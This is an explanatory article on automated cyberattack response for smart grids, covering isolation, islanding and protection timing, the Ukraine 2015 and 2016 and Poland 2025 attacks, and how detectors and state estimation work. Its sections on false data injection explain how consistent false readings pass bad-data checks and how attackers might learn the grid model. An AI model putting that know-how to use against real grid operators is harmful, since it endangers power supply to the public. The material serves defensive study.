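# Automated responses to cyberattacks on smart grids: isolation, islanding and rerouting of power

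## What is a smart grid made of, and which parts of it can be switched automatically?

A smart grid is an electricity grid whose operator measures and switches equipment over a digital communication network, in some places down to the supply of a single street. An attacker who gets into that network can reach the same equipment. An automated response system is software that selects grid or network actions in response to a detected attack and carries them out, with or without a person's approval. Such systems can block the compromised device, split the grid into islands that each run on their own generation, bring power to customers by another route, or trigger protection schemes that engineers prepared in advance.

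Automatic switching is much older than automated response to cyberattacks, and it takes three very different forms. Fixed protection opens a circuit when a measured value crosses a limit, and has always done so without anyone's approval. Programmed responses run a prepared procedure when a cyber alarm arrives. Learned systems select an action based on their training. Fixed protection has a long service record on real grids, but most of the evidence on programmed responses and learned systems comes from simulations and test beds (laboratory set-ups that imitate a grid and its control equipment).

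### From the generator to the customer

Power stations generate electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise this to 230,000 to 765,000 volts for long-distance transmission, because less energy is lost as heat at higher voltages. Other transformers lower the voltage again near the customers. Some large factories take their supply at 12,000 to 115,000 volts, and most homes take theirs at 120 and 240 volts. These North American figures come from *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report (2004) on a power failure that struck an area with some 50 million people.

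Transmission lines meet at substations, which hold transformers, control equipment and circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are switches that can interrupt even the very large current of a short circuit. Distribution feeders carry power from the substation through a district at medium voltage, and small transformers along the way lower the voltage for homes.

Opening a switch has different effects at these two levels. The transmission network is a mesh, and current divides among all the paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, or opposition to alternating current. Devices that could steer the flow are too expensive for general use, according to the Task Force. Suppose two parallel lines carry 300 megawatts between them and one has twice the impedance of the other. The low-impedance line carries 200 megawatts and the other carries 100. If a breaker opens the 200-megawatt line, the other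 has to carry all 300, even if that exceeds its rating. A feeder usually branches like a tree from a supply at one end. Opening a switch there blacks out everything beyond it until another switch connects that section to an adjacent feeder with spare capacity.

### From the control room to the breaker

Control room operators monitor and operate remote equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). To open a breaker, an operator selects it on a screen, and SCADA sends the command over fibre, radio or a telephone line to the substation's remote terminal unit (RTU), which also sends measurements back to the control room. The RTU closes a contact, current flows through the breaker's trip coil, and a mechanism pulls the breaker's contacts apart. The RTU then reports the breaker's new position. In many newer substations, microprocessor devices beside the breakers take commands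 directly over the network, and the RTU serves as a gateway or is left out.

Most SCADA systems collect each reading from the grid every two to six seconds, one after another, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). The readings are therefore taken at slightly different times. This is good enough for balancing the grid from minute to minute, but an automated response system that relies on SCADA data may already be several seconds behind when it starts to calculate.

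A protective relay operates the same trip coil more directly. It measures current, voltage or frequency locally and opens the breaker when the value crosses a set limit, sometimes after a short delay. On important lines, the relays at both ends also exchange signals, which makes the communication link part of the protection.

Protection can fail by not tripping when it should or by tripping when it shouldn't. The *Communications Systems Performance Guide for Electric Protection Systems* (2022), published by the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees reliability in the western grid, calls the assurance against the first failure dependability and the assurance against the second security. "Security" here does not mean cybersecurity. Improving dependability or security often reduces the other or slows the protection. For example, requiring a relay to receive three trip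 messages in a row before it acts makes a false trip less likely but delays a real one. Setting the alarm threshold of an automated response system involves much the same trade-off.

### Balance, limits and the loss of one component

Generators and batteries must together supply electricity at the instant customers use it. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 cycles a second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe, shows whether supply matches demand. NERC compares an interconnected grid to one large machine, with frequency as its speed. When demand exceeds supply, every generator slows and the frequency falls. It rises when there is too much supply. Large deviations from the normal frequency cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades.

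When a big power station drops out, the grid's frequency falls, and several responses counter the fall in turn. The rotating parts of the remaining generators release some of their stored energy during the first dozen seconds or so. Speed controllers called governors raise each generator's output over roughly 10 to 60 seconds, and central control returns the frequency to normal over one to ten minutes. In a Western example that NERC plots, the frequency was lowest about 10 seconds after the loss. Solar plants and batteries connect through electronic inverters and have no such rotating mass, though their controls can imitate its effect with varying success. If these responses are not enough, under-frequency load shedding disconnects customers in steps as the frequency falls.

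Voltage problems are more local. Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that moves in and out of the magnetic and electric fields of motors, transformers and lines. Under heavy load, reactive power travels only short distances, so a district can run short of it even when the grid as a whole is balanced. Voltage there then sags and, in a bad case, collapses. Voltage that is too high can break down insulation and cause arcs.

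Heat and stability both limit how much power a line can carry. Current heats the conductor, which stretches and sags, and a line that sags into a tree causes a short circuit. This may take minutes, which gives a person time to respond. Stability is a limit because, beyond a certain transfer, a fault or the loss of a line can throw generators out of step with each other within a few cycles, each a sixtieth of a second. No person can respond that quickly, so the response has to be automatic.

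Operators run the grid so that it would survive the loss of its most important generator or line, a rule called the N-1 criterion. After a component fails, they must identify the new worst case and readjust the grid. The policy in force in 2004 gave them at most 30 minutes to do this. A few areas, such as dense cities, follow a stricter standard and can withstand two simultaneous losses.

The N-1 criterion suits equipment that fails one piece at a time, but an attacker with access to SCADA can open several breakers together. A defensive action that takes a line out of service also counts as a loss, because it uses up the margin operators were keeping for the next accident.

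### Two kinds of isolation

"Isolating a compromised device" can mean two quite different operations.

The defender can cut the device off from the communication network, for instance by blocking its traffic at a firewall or disabling its network port. This doesn't open or close any breakers, and electricity can keep flowing through the equipment that the device controls. However, the control room can no longer monitor or control that equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the same "loss of view and loss of control" among the possible results of incidents that block the flow of information in an industrial control system.

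The defender can instead disconnect equipment from the power network by opening the breakers around it, which stops current flowing through it. Customers who depend on that equipment lose their supply unless another route exists. In a meshed network, the power it carried shifts to neighbouring lines.

Network isolation is often harmless, but on some lines it can disable high-speed protection or switch off the power. WECC describes a common scheme in which a relay trips at high speed only if it detects a fault and receives a signal from the relay at the far end. If the communication equipment at one end fails, the whole line loses its high-speed protection. For some lower-priority lines, WECC suggests considering a design in which the line trips whenever communication is lost. Blocking the relay's traffic on such a line would switch off the power. Whoever programs an automated response system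 therefore needs to know how each device behaves when it loses communication.

### The response chain and its timescales

A response to a fault or an attack follows the same steps: detect the problem, locate it, choose an action, act, check the result, and restore normal service. One example is automatic feeder switching, which the industry calls fault location, isolation and service restoration. It is a form of reconfiguration, which means opening and closing switches so that power reaches customers by a different route. Oracle's software manual *Fault Location, Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* describes a version that starts when it receives a signal that a breaker has tripped and locked open. Fault indicators along the feeder narrow down the damaged section. The program runs a power-flow calculation using the loads from before the trip, and draws up a switching plan that isolates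 the section and, where possible, restores customers on either side. Customers on the damaged section wait for the repair crew.

Such systems work on real feeders. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers 266 operations at five utilities. According to the trade magazine T&D World, the study found that the systems cut the number of customers interrupted in an outage by up to 45% and customer-minutes without power by up to 51%. Cyberattacks did not cause those outages, though, and the software's measurements were generally reliable.

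Feeder switching can restore the undamaged parts of a line "in seconds", according to NEMA, an American association of electrical manufacturers, whose members have a commercial interest in the claim. WECC's *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) gives the time allowed for remedial action schemes to respond to each type of problem. These schemes are preplanned automatic actions, such as tripping a generator or shedding load, that are triggered by defined grid conditions.

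| Action | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Relay at one end of a line signals a trip to the other end | At most 25 to 67 milliseconds, depending on the line's importance; the breaker then usually needs more than two cycles (33 milliseconds) | WECC |
| Under-frequency load shedding | Fractions of a second to seconds after frequency reaches the set value | NERC |
| Remedial action scheme, short-term instability | A few cycles, usually under one second | WECC |
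| Remedial action scheme, slow voltage collapse | Several seconds | WECC |
| Remedial action scheme, overheating line | Up to several minutes | WECC |
| Automatic feeder switching | Seconds | NEMA |
| Central control of generation, including dispatchers' manual adjustments | One to ten minutes | NERC |
| Operators return the grid to N-1 | At most 30 minutes (2004 policy) | U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force |

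The relay times are recommended maximums and exclude the time the first relay needs to detect the fault, while the remedial action times are the longest the physics allows, and a given scheme may act faster. The figures still differ by far more than these caveats could explain. With a link that takes the full 25 milliseconds, a two-cycle breaker clears a fault a little under 60 milliseconds after detection, usually before SCADA has collected its next reading.

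All the times in the table are measured from an electrical event. A cyber alarm may come much earlier, while the intruder is still exploring and every voltage is normal. The time available then depends on the attacker's plans, so no design guide can specify it. It may be hours, which is ample time for a person to decide, or the first breaker may open a second after the alarm.

### Who or what chooses the action

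With fixed rules, engineers choose the action long before the event. They set a limit in a relay, or use simulations to decide which generator a remedial action scheme should trip if a particular line fails. Anyone can then read and test the rule.

With optimisation, a program chooses the switching plan when the event happens. It uses a mathematical model of the grid and current measurements to search for the plan that best meets a stated goal, such as the fewest customers without power, while keeping lines and voltages within their limits. Errors in the model or the measurements can produce a bad plan. False data injection, an attack that alters measurements so that operators or software misjudge the state of the grid, can therefore spoil a plan without altering the program.

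A learned system is trained to turn measurements into actions, either on recorded examples or by trial and error in a simulator. Because no engineer wrote the rule it follows, engineers can't look that rule up as they would a relay setting, and they have to rely on tests for confidence in the system.

Whichever method a system uses to choose an action, it can be given more or less authority to carry it out. With a human in the loop, no action happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. Oracle's *Manage Automatic Fault Recovery (FLISR)* describes one application that can run in a closed loop or in a manual role, where an operator has to intervene before any device moves. NIST advises designers to let a control system step down from full automation to an emergency mode with operators more involved,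 and from there to fully manual operation.

The times in the table limit how a person can oversee each action. A person can approve a feeder plan or the relief of an overheating line if the utility accepts some delay. A relay trip happens too quickly for anyone to approve it or stop it halfway. For actions that fast, a human on the loop can only reverse the switching afterwards.

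## How have grid operators responded to real cyberattacks?

Attackers cut power to customers in Ukraine in December 2015 and again in December 2016. Both times, the grid companies' staff switched equipment to manual mode and restored power within hours. An attack on Poland's energy sector in December 2025 caused no blackout, but it stopped a turbine and cut grid operators' contact with at least 30 wind and solar farms.

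### Ukraine, 2015

At about 3:35 p.m. on 23 December 2015, attackers began disconnecting substations at Kyivoblenergo, a regional electricity distributor in Ukraine. Within half an hour, they also struck two other distributors. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, and E-ISAC, through which North American utilities share information about threats. The attackers had stolen employees' logins. They took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened the breakers through the companies' SCADA systems.

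The number of substations is uncertain. E-ISAC lists 30 for Kyivoblenergo alone, but elsewhere gives "at least 27" for all three companies and adds that the true figure is probably higher. *Cyberattacks on Power Systems* (Presekal, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2025) gives 30 as the total for all three companies.

The attackers also tried to slow the restoration. They wiped workstations and servers and corrupted the converters that pass commands from the SCADA network to the substation equipment, so an operator could not have closed the breakers from the control room even with a repaired workstation. The attackers scheduled a shutdown of backup power supplies and flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

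Staff restored power by going to the substations, switching them from automatic to manual mode and closing the breakers by hand, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. Kyivoblenergo restored power to all 80,000 of its affected customers by 6:56 p.m., just under three and a half hours after the first disconnection. Across the three companies, restoration took three to six hours. The method worked because closing a breaker by hand doesn't require the converters or the control room.

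SANS warns that utilities more reliant on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Manual restoration requires breakers that still have usable local controls and enough people who know the switching procedures and can reach the substations. Automation tends to reduce the number of such people, since a utility that switches remotely has less reason to keep crews nearby.

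The distributors also restored power much faster than they restored their control systems. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, from the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA, reports the results of a U.S. government team's interviews with staff at the affected companies. When it appeared two months after the attack, all three distributors were still operating under constraints. The team could not review the technical evidence independently, but the interviews and the companies' documents supported one another.

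Cutting off remote access before 3:35 p.m. could have stopped the attackers and prevented the blackout with little disruption to customers, because losing SCADA does not normally interrupt supply. The SANS account cites its author's experience of many such systems failing for a time without any outage. A few minutes later, cutting off access would have protected only the breakers that were still closed, and the open ones would have stayed open until someone reached them.

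E-ISAC estimates that the attackers had been inside for more than six months, which left plenty of time to act earlier. Press accounts suggested that nobody was continuously monitoring the control networks for intruders. The main delay was in noticing the attack, and an automated response system can't shorten that delay without an alarm to trigger it.

E-ISAC advises utilities to rehearse cutting remote access, separating control systems from other networks and isolating suspicious computers. It also recommends being able to pause control commands from any machine that operators no longer trust. CISA tells companies to make contingency plans that assume the control system itself is working against safe operation. This assumption poses a problem for automated response software that relies on SCADA both to decide when to open breakers and to open them, because attackers in Ukraine had taken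 over the SCADA systems. E-ISAC suggests that the three Ukrainian distributors were interesting targets partly because they could open breakers remotely at many substations.

### Ukraine, 2016

The second blackout began around midnight on 17 December 2016 and affected a smaller area, northern Kyiv and places nearby. It centred on a single 330,000-volt transmission substation. The head of Ukrenergo, the national transmission company, put the loss at 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the city's night-time consumption, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*.

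Ukrenergo's staff switched the equipment to manual mode and began restoring supply 30 minutes later. They finished within an hour and 15 minutes, according to a post by the company's head quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). This was much faster than the year before, but it is weak evidence that the defenders had improved, because the 2015 attack affected dozens of substations belonging to three companies, while the 2016 attack mainly affected one substation.

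In 2015 people operated the breakers remotely, so cutting their connection would have stopped them. The 2016 attack may not have needed a connection, because two security companies identified malicious software that could send breaker commands by itself at a preset time. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) points out that such software needs no contact with its makers once it is in place, so dividing the network into separate segments is not enough to stop it. An automated system that responds to an alarm by blocking outside connections would not prevent the software from sending its commands.

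When E-ISAC published its analysis, Ukrenergo had not confirmed finding this software, and E-ISAC rated its use in the blackout only "possibly true". The software was real, however, and contained two activation dates, 17 and 20 December. E-ISAC therefore warned that restored power may not last if defenders fail to find every copy. An operator who closes the breakers and stands down after 75 minutes may face the same commands three days later.

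The attackers may also have planned for operators to restore power. The industrial security company Dragos reports that they tried to disable protective relays at the substation and failed. Dragos believes the blackout was a first step and the relays were the final target, because without them equipment can be physically damaged. SecurityWeek attributes this view to Dragos researcher Joe Slowik, who believes the attackers wanted wider outages and a destructive event.

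Slowik's view is an interpretation of what the attackers intended, and their attempt failed, but it still gives a reason to be careful with fast restoration. If staff close a breaker on a line whose relay no longer works, the relay won't clear a fault on that line, and the current can damage equipment before another device interrupts it. Software that closes breakers automatically after an attack would run the same risk sooner. Before restoring power, staff or software should check that the protection still works, using something other than status messages from a network the attacker may control.

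### Poland, 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a large combined heat and power plant, a smaller one and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's three national computer security incident response teams, covers all of these except the smaller plant.

The attackers got into the substations that connect the farms to the distribution grid, where they corrupted the software of the RTUs or deleted their files. The distribution operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. Analyses showed that losing all 30 farms would not have affected the stability of the Polish grid at the time.

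As in Ukraine, damaging the communication equipment didn't open or close any breakers. At the farms, though, generation was never interrupted, so the defenders only had to repair equipment. Besides the RTUs, the attackers had disabled converters at every farm. At some farms, they had also disabled protection and control relays or the computers that display the substation's status. They slowed the repairs by giving the converters new passwords and unreachable network addresses.

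The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, had a worse morning. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the attack from logs:

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December | The attacker starts scanning a distribution operator's private mobile network and gets from there into the plant's control network |
| 25 December | The attacker connects to three of the plant's industrial controllers, probably in preparation |
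| 29 December, 5:30 a.m. | The attacker becomes active in the plant's network again |
| 7:00 a.m. | The attack on the control systems stops a steam turbine and the water treatment system |
| 7:30 a.m. | Staff begin recovery |
| 10:10 a.m. | The attacker's last observed activity in the plant's network |
| 10:40 a.m. | The attacker resets the router at the wind farm that had served as the way in |

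The attacker had switched the controllers to stop mode and set a password so that staff could not restart or reprogram them. Staff restored the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, so the company first assumed that their engineers had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew of the other incidents. The company's assumption was reasonable but wrong. An alarm system at the plant would have had the same local evidence, without the knowledge of other incidents that changed the diagnosis.

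Recovery started while the attacker was still in the network, and the attacker stayed there for another two hours and 40 minutes. CERT Polska does not report a second shutdown, but the staff are not known to have done anything to prevent one. The route into the plant stayed open until the attacker damaged the controller that had served as the gateway. Reloading a controller undoes the attacker's last action but does not remove the attacker, so a program that restores equipment automatically could end up repeatedly restarting equipment that the attacker keeps stopping.

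The factory resets shortened the outage, but they also deleted the controllers' logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. The investigation took more than three months. A utility can preserve some logs through a reset by sending them to a separate system as events happen. CERT Polska recommends central logging for the devices that connect a plant to private mobile networks.

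### What would automatic disconnection of the farms have achieved?

An automated response system could have treated the loss of 30 RTUs in one day as an attack and disconnected the farms from the grid. CERT Polska made no finding on whether this would have helped, so any answer is an inference from the facts it reports.

The main benefit of opening a farm's breaker would have been certainty that an intruder could no longer use that farm to disturb the grid, for instance by stopping many farms together at a difficult moment or by switching them on and off. The case for disconnection is strongest in the two cases where the attackers had also disabled protection and control relays, because a fault there might have lasted longer than it should, depending on the site's backup protection.

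Disconnecting all of the farms would have removed their output on a cold winter day, the same loss of generation that the attackers could have caused but didn't. The grid could have withstood that loss that day, but applying the same rule to several hundred farms might remove more power than the reserves could replace.

Disconnecting the farms would also have been difficult in practice, because a farm could not receive a command to disconnect once its RTU was disabled. The control room would have had to act before the RTU failed, or a device at the farm would have had to open the breaker automatically whenever communication stopped, as in WECC's design for lower-priority lines. At a wind farm, automatic disconnection would turn every failure of the communication link into a loss of generation, and it would let attackers shut down 30 farms just by disabling the RTUs. Reconnecting the farms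 would then have required repairing the link or visiting each site in snow.

Electrical disconnection would not have protected the smaller heat and power plant. The attacker reached it through a wind farm's mobile router and the distribution operator's private mobile network, and opening a breaker at the wind farm affects neither. Cutting the router off from the mobile network would have blocked this route. This had to happen before 7:00 a.m. on 29 December to keep the turbine running, and preferably when the scanning started 11 days earlier. An alarm triggered by the router going offline would have come more than three and a half hours after the turbine stopped.

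Cutting off that one router would have caused relatively little disruption. The operator might have lost remote contact with one wind farm, which could have gone on generating. A fixed block on unneeded connections between devices would have been even less disruptive. The private network allowed any connected device to contact any other, and CERT Polska recommends blocking such connections unless they are needed. The block would have closed this route from the wind farm to the plant without anyone having to detect the attack.

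On these facts, leaving the farms connected to the grid while isolating the compromised communication equipment seems better. That assessment would be different if the attackers had started to switch the farms' output, or if the farms had supplied a much larger share of Poland's power.

### What did software do without a person's approval?

One automatic defence did work during the Polish attack, on ordinary computers at the large heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers. The attackers launched a wiper, a program that destroys files, and antivirus software did not detect it. The plant also ran endpoint detection and response software, which monitors how programs behave and can stop them. This software had placed decoy files on the computers that legitimate programs would not need to alter. When the wiper began to overwrite these files, the software halted it on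 more than 100 machines, according to CERT Polska. The attackers tried a slightly modified version the same day, which also failed.

A person could hardly have approved more than 100 separate interventions in time to save the files. This is good evidence for responding automatically to attacks on computers, but it only partly supports opening breakers automatically. The decoy files gave an unusually clear signal. A false alarm would have stopped a program on an office machine, which someone could have restarted, whereas one that opens a breaker can cut off customers or overload a neighbouring line. Opening breakers also would not have stopped the wiper.

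The defence also came late in the intrusion. Software at the same plant had recorded a probable theft of login details months earlier, yet an intruder could still operate there in December. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attacker was behind both. The automatic defence stopped the destructive program, but removing the person who launched it was a separate task.

People made the decisions on the power side. Ukrainian crews closed breakers, Ukrenergo's staff took over a substation manually, and Polish plant staff reloaded their controllers. The published accounts do not describe any automated system that opened or closed a breaker because of a cyber alarm, or any AI system that isolated part of the grid. According to CERT Polska, a language model probably wrote part of the file-destroying script that the attackers used against the manufacturing company.

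The restorations in Ukraine and Poland provide field evidence for manual operation by companies that still had the staff and local controls for it, but none for automated grid switching against an attacker, whether the software follows a prepared procedure or has learned to choose for itself. These attacks cover only two countries, so another utility may have let software isolate part of a live grid after a cyber alarm, and it might have good reasons not to publish the case.

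## How does a system decide that a device is compromised, and how does it cut the device off?

At the Polish heat and power plant, a program that overwrote a decoy file was almost certainly hostile. Evidence from substations is seldom this clear. An attacker, a short circuit or a technician doing maintenance can all make a breaker open unexpectedly. Detection software therefore combines evidence from the communication network with measurements from the grid to estimate how likely an attack is. Whether to isolate the device depends on that probability and on how much harm isolation would do if the device turned out to be healthy.

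### Evidence from the network and from the grid

A message on a control network has a header, which gives the sender, the receiver and the type of message, and a payload, which holds the measurement or command. Headers and timing can reveal a flood of messages, an unknown sender or a message that someone has recorded and sent again. The system can also check physical measurements against each other, because the laws of electricity relate the voltages and currents at neighbouring points.

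Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, measured how much it helps to use physical and network data together. They cut recordings of normal operation and five kinds of attack into half-second windows. They described each window by 22 physical quantities, such as average voltage and breaker position, and 12 network quantities, such as the number of data packets. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then classified the windows. It scored 0.77 with physical data alone, 0.85 with network data alone and 0.96 with both, where 1 is a perfect classification.

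The same study shows that the 0.96 is too high. The researchers had shuffled the windows, so the training data contained near-copies of the test windows. When they trained the classifier on earlier data and tested it on later data, the average fell to 0.88. Even that may be too high, because each attack came from a separate recording, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the recording.

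Another of their tests used only the headers of control traffic from real and virtual substations. The software flagged 98% of the two-minute windows in which an attacker blocked reports and 87% of those in which the attacker replayed messages, but only 11% of those in which the attacker changed a value. The changed value is in the payload, so no analysis of headers can find it. The software also flagged 2.4% of normal windows, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift, which the researchers consider too many for a working control room.

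Combined evidence can also help a person tell an attack from an ordinary fault. *Advanced Grid Operational Technology Edge-Level Threat Detection* (Hupp, Hasandka and colleagues, 2023) describes software from the U.S. National Renewable Energy Laboratory and the manufacturer Eaton that matches intrusion alerts with grid events by their timing and summarises them for operators. The software was tested with real Eaton equipment connected to a simulated 13-node feeder (hardware-in-the-loop testing). In one test, an intruder positioned between the control system and a substation switched the substation off, and the software combined the network alert and the equipment's data in a single report. The software only informs operators, who still have to decide what to isolate.

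### How state estimation flags bad data

Control rooms check physical measurements mainly through state estimation. The "state" is the voltage and phase angle at every node, or bus, of the grid. Software calculates the state that best fits all the available readings, using the equation

z = h(x) + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the state, h is the set of power-flow equations that give the readings a state should produce, and e is measurement error. The program looks for the x that minimises

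J = Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²

where σᵢ is the typical error of meter i. Each term compares a reading with its calculated value, and accurate meters count for more.

The check works because there are more readings than unknowns. In the 14-bus grid that Hoque and colleagues simulated, 72 readings determine 27 unknowns, which leaves 45 spare. With ordinary measurement errors, J averages about 45 and exceeds 70 only 1% of the time, so the software flags any value above 70. To find the faulty meter, it looks for the reading that differs most from its calculated value, relative to the error expected there.

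For example, a substation might receive 100 megawatts over one line and send out 60 and 40 over two others. Each line has a meter with a typical error of 2 megawatts, and losses are negligible. An attacker changes the 60 reading to 90, so the outgoing readings add up to 130 while the incoming reading is still 100. The best fit spreads the 30-megawatt gap evenly across the three readings, giving outgoing flows of 80 and 30 and an incoming flow of 110. Each reading differs from the fit by 10 megawatts, so J = 3 × (10/2)² = 75. With only one spare reading, the 1% limit is about 6.6, so the software flags an error. However, it can't tell which meter is wrong, because all three readings differ from the fit by the same amount.

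### Why consistent false data passes

Suppose the attacker also changes the incoming reading from 100 to 130. The three readings now agree, so J is zero and no alarm is raised. The false data injection has succeeded, and the control room has a wrong picture of the substation.

The same method works on a whole grid. The attacker chooses a false state x′ and adds h(x′) − h(x) to the readings. The estimator then produces x′, and every mismatch stays the same. In a simulation, Hoque and colleagues shifted one phase angle by 4 degrees this way, and J stayed at its normal average of 43.6. Lowering the alarm limit doesn't solve the problem. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) explains that operators set the limit to give a chosen false-positive rate, and that the check detects a consistent attack no more often than it raises a false alarm.

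Such an attack is difficult to carry out. It usually requires control of many meters at once, although *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) points out that the layout of some grids lets an attacker succeed with only a few. The attacker also needs to know how the readings depend on one another. In the simulations by Hoque and colleagues, attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect, because they made large changes that didn't fit together.

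Keeping the grid model secret may not be enough. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows how an attacker could learn the relationships from old measurements. All physically possible sets of readings form a curved surface, and J measures how far the actual readings are from it. An ordinary neural network trained to reproduce old readings can produce readings off this surface as soon as someone alters its internal values. Xiao and Weng therefore built the power-flow equations into the network in their general form, which is the same for every alternating-current grid, and learned the rest from the data. They tested the method on simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses.

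An attacker may even benefit from being detected. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath, 2015) describes an attack in which the false readings are consistent with one another and the estimator rejects correct readings as bad data. This attack requires fewer compromised meters than an undetectable one. It is especially dangerous for an automated response system, which might isolate an accurate meter and leave the compromised ones connected.

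The table shows how often each kind of evidence detected three attacks on Hoque and colleagues' simulated 14-bus grid. The detector wrongly flagged about 6% of normal cases, so a detection rate of 6% or 7% is no better than chance.

| Evidence | Abnormal network traffic | Crude false values | Consistent false values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Physical only | 6% | 99% | 7% |
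| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

Comparing successive states of the grid can help detect an attack. One test predicts the next state from recent ones and adds up the prediction errors to reveal sudden jumps. But if an attacker shifts an angle slowly enough, the prediction adapts to the false trend. Another test learns how voltages and angles normally vary together as demand changes, and flags states that depart from this pattern, even if the change was gradual. On a simulated 118-bus grid, Hoque and colleagues found that both tests detected every attack that moved an angle by 0.1 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, the prediction test detected 14% of attacks and the pattern test 48%. An attacker can also imitate the normal pattern by coordinating changes at several buses.

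### What an alarm is worth

When attacks are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose software checks each of 100 substations once an hour. That makes 100 × 24 × 365 = 876,000 checks a year, of which we assume 10 involve real attacks. If the detector catches 99% of attacks (its sensitivity) and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks on healthy substations (its false-positive rate), it will raise about 10 true alarms and 876 false ones. The probability that any one alarm is real is therefore about 1%.

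A second check can greatly increase the probability that an alarm is real. Suppose it detects 90% of attacks, wrongly flags 1% of healthy substations, and errs independently of the first detector. If the system requires both to raise an alarm, about nine true alarms and about nine false ones remain, so the probability rises to about 50%. However, the system then misses roughly one more attack a year.

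| Checks that must agree | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 9.9 | 876 | 1.1% |
| Both, independent | 8.9 | 8.8 | 50% |
| Both, but the attacker feeds the second consistent false data | 0.1 | 8.8 | 1.1% |

In the last row, an attacker can fool the second check, so it flags attacked substations no more often than healthy ones, 1% of the time. Together, the two checks would catch about one attack every ten years and still raise nine false alarms a year.

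An attacker who controls both sources can also make them raise an alarm about a healthy substation, and the software would then calculate a 50% probability of attack from faked evidence. Maintenance can have a similar effect if it causes unusual traffic and unusual measurements at the same time. The second check should therefore use equipment and communication links that someone who has compromised the first can't reach. It might, for example, be a vote among several relays, provided that a single stolen login doesn't give access to all of them.

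The 0.1% false-positive rate is also hard to achieve. Hoque and colleagues measured a rate of 2.4% on network headers, which would produce about 21,000 false alarms a year from the same 876,000 verdicts. The comparison is rough because their software judged two-minute windows instead of whole hours, but it suggests that research detectors may be far from accurate enough to trigger a switch safely.

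### How sure must the system be?

A 50% chance of being wrong may be acceptable for one action and far too high for another. Let p be the probability that the device is under attack, C the cost of isolating it if it is healthy, and L the loss that isolation avoids if it is under attack. On average, isolation costs (1 − p)C and saves pL. It is worthwhile if

pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the rule is

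**act if p > C/(C + L).**

Suppose that isolating a healthy substation leaves customers short of 50 megawatt-hours, and isolating an attacked one prevents a shortfall of 950. Isolation is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 50/(50 + 950), or 5%. After an alarm from the first check alone, the probability is only 1.1%, and isolating the substation would prevent an average shortfall of about 11 megawatt-hours but cause one of about 49. After two independent alarms, it would prevent about 479 megawatt-hours of shortfall and cause about 25.

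L includes only the loss that isolation can still prevent. In Ukraine in 2015, that loss fell sharply once the attackers had opened the breakers. If L in the example drops from 950 to 50 megawatt-hours, the threshold rises from 5% to 50%.

The rule also explains why a system might start with mild actions. If an action does harm equivalent to losing 1 megawatt-hour and prevents a loss of 950, its threshold is about 0.1%, so a single alarm is enough to justify it. But mild actions often prevent less. If this one prevented a loss of only 50 megawatt-hours, its threshold would be about 2%, and a single alarm would not be enough.

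Real values of C and L are much harder to obtain. L depends on what the attacker intends to do, and C changes with the weather, the load and which equipment is already out of service. The harm from isolating several substations can also exceed the sum of the harms from isolating each one alone, since the grid may be able to do without any one of them but not all of them. A faulty software update could make dozens of devices look suspicious at once, and a rule that considers them one at a time would isolate them all.

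*Software Defined Cyber-Physical Testbed for Analysis of Automated Cyber Responses* (Vaagensmith, Rieger and colleagues, 2019), from Idaho National Laboratory (INL) and Iowa State University, proposes a simpler method. Engineers would draw up a "response matrix", a list of possible actions with an assessment of how each would affect the grid. The software would first take the action least likely to disrupt normal operation, check whether the problem had gone away, and if not, try the next. If nothing worked, it would call a person. This keeps C low, but the least disruptive action may not be the one most likely to stop the attack, and a fast attacker can do damage while the software works through the list.

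### Refusing commands and setting changes

A device can stay connected but reject some of the instructions it receives. If a relay rejects new settings, it goes on protecting the line with the old ones, and the main drawback is a delay for any engineer with a legitimate change to make. Rejecting breaker commands from the control room has a more serious drawback, because operators may need to switch that breaker during an emergency.

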